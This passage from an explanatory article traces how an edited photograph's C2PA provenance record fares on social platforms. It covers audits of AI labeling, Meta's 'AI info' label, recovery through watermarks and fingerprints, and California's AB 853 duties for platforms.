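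Adobe has shown limited interest in letting users avoid AI. After an earlier round of AI features, it had no plans to offer versions of its apps without AI for artists who object to the technology, according to Shibu's *Adobe Says Creators 'Need to Embrace' AI*. A request on Adobe's forum for a master switch had 158 votes in June 2026, and D Fosse wrote that the company had promised to "look into that".

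## Uploading the photograph: which platforms remove, keep or show the record

The photographer now posts the flooded-street JPEG to Instagram, LinkedIn and several other sites. The record was valid when the file left Photoshop, but most people who see the picture online won't be able to read it.

### How an upload destroys the record

Platforms rarely show viewers the file that a user uploaded. Their software decodes the JPEG into pixels, shrinks the picture to suit different screens and compresses each version into a new file. The manifest is a separate block of data in the original file, so it is lost unless the software copies it. Even if the software copied the manifest unchanged, the new file wouldn't match the content hash.

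A platform could preserve the history as an editing program does, by checking the uploaded file's manifest, resizing the picture and signing a new manifest that lists the uploaded file as an ingredient. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that platforms explore adding manifests when they transform a file.

There are four possible outcomes for the record:

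- **Removed:** the copy on the platform has no manifest.
- **Kept but hidden:** the manifest is still in the file, but viewers have to download the picture and open it in the Inspect tool or similar software.
- **Turned into a label:** the platform reads the manifest and displays its own short notice, such as "AI info".
- **Shown in full:** viewers can see the signer, edits and ingredients on the platform.

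A platform can also read a manifest, add a label and then remove the manifest, so a label doesn't show that the record survived.

### Tests of the major platforms

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* tested a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Reporters confirmed that the file had a C2PA record naming OpenAI and generative AI, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open.

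The Post tested only one clip, but in the same month Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, completed a larger audit of AI labels. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate for images, at 55%. Of the videos, TikTok labeled only those made with its own AI tool.

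Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table combines the results with what the companies had said about labeling:

| Platform | Record and label, October 2025 (The Washington Post) | AI content labeled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Removed, no label | 15 of 105 images | Requires labels on realistic AI images since December 2026 |
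| Facebook | Removed, no label | Not tested | Same as Instagram |
| LinkedIn | Removed, no label | 67% | Said in 2024 it would use Content Credentials to label AI video |
| Pinterest | Removed, no label | 67% | Said in April 2025 it would use them to label AI images |
| TikTok | Removed, no label | About one third | Said in 2024 it would use them to label AI video |
| YouTube | Removed, notice in description | About 50% | Said in October 2025 that adoption would take time |
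| Snapchat | Removed, no label | Not tested | No apparent ties to Content Credentials |
| X | Removed, no label | Not tested | Left C2PA after Elon Musk bought Twitter |

Some missing labels were not the platforms' fault. According to IPTC, the press standards body, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit, so the files they failed to label must have come from Google's or Meta's tools. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA data to pictures from its meta.ai site. The device used for the upload also affected the result.

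Both tests used content from AI generators, and neither examined Photoshop files separately. The flood picture is a real photograph with some editing. If the photographer used no AI, the picture's optional credential gives a platform no reason to add an AI label, so Indicator's percentages don't apply. The Post's result is more relevant because it concerns the record itself, but platforms may process photographs differently from videos.

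### Meta's labels for retouched photographs

In May 2024 Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to posts when it detected standard AI signals in the file or the user declared that they had used AI. Lawler reports in *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'* that photographers complained after the label appeared on real pictures they had retouched in programs such as Photoshop. Meta had detected AI use, but its label made edited photographs sound generated. In *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study submitted to Partnership on AI, Meta acknowledges that even minor AI edits triggered the label.

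At that time Instagram required users to declare realistic AI video and audio but not images. A photographer could therefore follow the rules, declare nothing and still have a photo labelled.

Meta changed its label's wording to "AI info" in July 2024. According to Data Phoenix, it later moved the label from the post to the post's menu for content that was only edited with AI. This made the label less misleading on lightly retouched photographs but made serious manipulation easier to miss.

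Meta still described this arrangement on a help page from spring 2026. The "AI info" label appears on the post if Meta's systems detect a signal that AI created the picture, but viewers have to open the menu to see it if the signal indicates only that AI modified the picture. The flood picture would therefore be treated the same whether the photographer had used Firefly to remove a bottle or to add a boat full of stranded people.

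On December 2, 2026, Meta announced stricter rules for Instagram and Facebook. Realistic AI-generated images now need a label, as realistic video and audio already did (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Meta will limit the reach of unlabeled posts and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Creators can make a post eligible for recommendations again by adding the label, or ask for a review if they think Meta has made a mistake.

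Meta doesn't require labels on minimally edited images, so the photograph with the bottle removed would probably be exempt. The one with the invented boat is harder to classify because most of it is still a real photograph, and Adobe's automatic AI label may be the same for both edits.

Enforcement will also depend on how well Meta detects AI content. In September, gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) described users' complaints that Instagram had labeled pictures edited with Canva's background remover but left AI-generated images unlabeled. These complaints don't establish an error rate, but Indicator's audit also found that Instagram missed most AI images. Under the new rules, a photographer could lose part of their audience because of a mistake.

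### Recovering a removed record

When photographers export a picture, they can publish its record to the Content Credentials cloud, Adobe's public store of records, in case a platform later removes the manifest. If that happens, software needs another way to connect the picture with its stored record.

One method hides an identifier in the pixels as an invisible watermark. A decoder may still be able to read it after someone resizes or compresses the picture. The decoder then uses the identifier to look up the manifest in the store.

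Image fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged. Software makes a simplified version of the picture and uses it to compute a short code called a soft hash. Unlike a content hash, a soft hash is designed to stay the same after minor edits. To find a record, the software computes the soft hash of the online copy and searches a database for a match.

Both methods can fail. Different pictures can produce the same soft hash, so Young and colleagues recommend that people review possible matches. Skilled attackers can remove even advanced watermarks with little visible damage, or forge a watermark to link a picture to the wrong record. If a watermark detector is public, an attacker can keep altering a picture and testing it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Both methods also fail if the store doesn't contain the manifest, even when the identifier is correct.

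Companies also have not settled how their stores should work together. Young and colleagues call for research into whether to combine them in a central collection or use a decentralized system. Until companies agree, a search of Adobe's store may miss a record that another company holds.

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence that a file was the one its signer had signed and that the record was unchanged. These 20 combinations came down to two situations:

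1. The file still has a valid manifest, and its content hash matches.
2. The manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose content hash matches the file.

The second situation would help if a website removed the manifest but left the data covered by the hash unchanged. It wouldn't help with a typical copy of the flood picture on social media, because resizing and recompression change that data. A watermark might still lead an editor to the right record, but it couldn't show that the copy was unaltered. It might lead to the same record even if someone had painted a car out of the picture before reposting it.

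Young and colleagues advise against showing such low-confidence results to the public, since people may trust them too much, but consider the results useful for investigators, who can compare the pictures and look for other evidence. A picture editor could likewise compare the online copy with the preview in the recovered record.

The analysis also assumes favorable conditions, in which software creates and signs the media in a secure online system. Photographers usually edit on their own computers, where Young and colleagues consider records harder to protect. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so the report's conclusion that no method is foolproof comes from one of the standard's backers.

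Recovery can make a genuine photograph look fake. In one attack the report describes, someone makes a trivial edit to a real picture with a generative tool and circulates the result. The new record accurately states that AI modified the picture, but a website that reads only the watermark might label the picture as AI-generated, which would help anyone who wanted to discredit it. Young and colleagues recommend showing the original picture and the edited area, so that viewers can see how little changed. They also want platforms to let users download the complete manifest.

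### How widely people use the records

There is no single measure of the system's adoption. CAI membership shows only interest, since members don't have to attach records to their own files or display the records attached to other people's.

The number of supporting products is a better measure of what is possible. Young and colleagues list cameras from Leica, Nikon and Canon, along with Google's Pixel 10 phone, and C2PA publishes a registry of products that have passed its conformance program. But neither the list nor the registry shows how often people use the feature.

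No public count exists of Photoshop or Lightroom exports with a record. Indicator reports that companies have added machine-readable tags to AI content billions of times, but that figure doesn't measure how many photographs have a C2PA record of their editing history.

The Post's test remains the clearest measure of whether platforms display the record, and none of the eight platforms let viewers open it. The audits show that platforms have since become better at labeling AI content, but a label contains much less information than a full editing history.

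There is also no public figure for how many viewers open Content Credentials. The nearest substitute comes from Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, which counts how often people saw its "AI info" label between October 1 and 29, 2024, and how often they clicked it or took a similar action:

| Platform | Label views | Label actions | Actions per 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | About 7 |
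| Instagram | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | About 6 |
| Threads | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | About 320 |

Meta counted a view whenever the label appeared on a screen, even if the person didn't notice it, and the same person could see many labels. The rates therefore don't show what share of users ever opened one. But they suggest that only a small part of a picture's audience sees details that require a click. When TikTok announced its own labels, Fortune (2024) similarly wrote that the history in Content Credentials could show whether AI had created something or only edited it, but that users would have to know what to look for.

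Critics argue that the industry treats joining the effort as equivalent to using the standard. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, have seats on C2PA's steering committee, yet their platforms removed the record in The Washington Post's test. The Verge called C2PA's progress after four years "still all but invisible". Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement the standard and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

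Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's content authenticity work and the CAI, told The Verge that there was "meaningful progress across the industry". In 2025, Parsons acknowledged to Indicator that display was "inconsistent" and said that some platforms read C2PA data internally without showing it to users. Parsons expected more platforms to display it in the coming months.

The March audit partly supports this reply, since four of the five platforms labeled a larger share of AI content than in October. But it doesn't address the criticism about the full record. A photographer who adds a name and editing history gets little benefit if a platform reads the manifest only to decide whether to add an AI label.

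### California's rules for platforms from January 2027

California lawmakers have decided not to rely on voluntary adoption. AB 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, amends the California AI Transparency Act to cover large online platforms as well as AI providers. The platform duties are due to begin in January 2027. According to Young and colleagues, platforms will have to:

- detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard;
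- keep that data and any digital signature, as far as this is technically feasible;
- tell users when the data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera or other device captured it;
- give users an easy way to inspect the available data.

If platforms follow these rules, viewers of the flood picture should be able to inspect at least part of its record. They may not see the photographer's name, because the law refers to "system provenance data", which suggests information about the device or software rather than the person using it.

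The words "technically feasible" are open to dispute. A platform could argue that it can't keep a valid record because it has to resize every picture. That argument would be weak if the platform could sign a new manifest after resizing, as Young and colleagues suggest, though it would have to change how it processes uploads.

Young and colleagues also warn that the law could lead platforms to display unreliable information, because its reference to widely adopted standards may cover unprotected Exif and IPTC data. Someone could change the date on an old flood photograph, and a platform might present it as a picture of a current flood. They recommend that platforms clearly separate such data from securely signed records.
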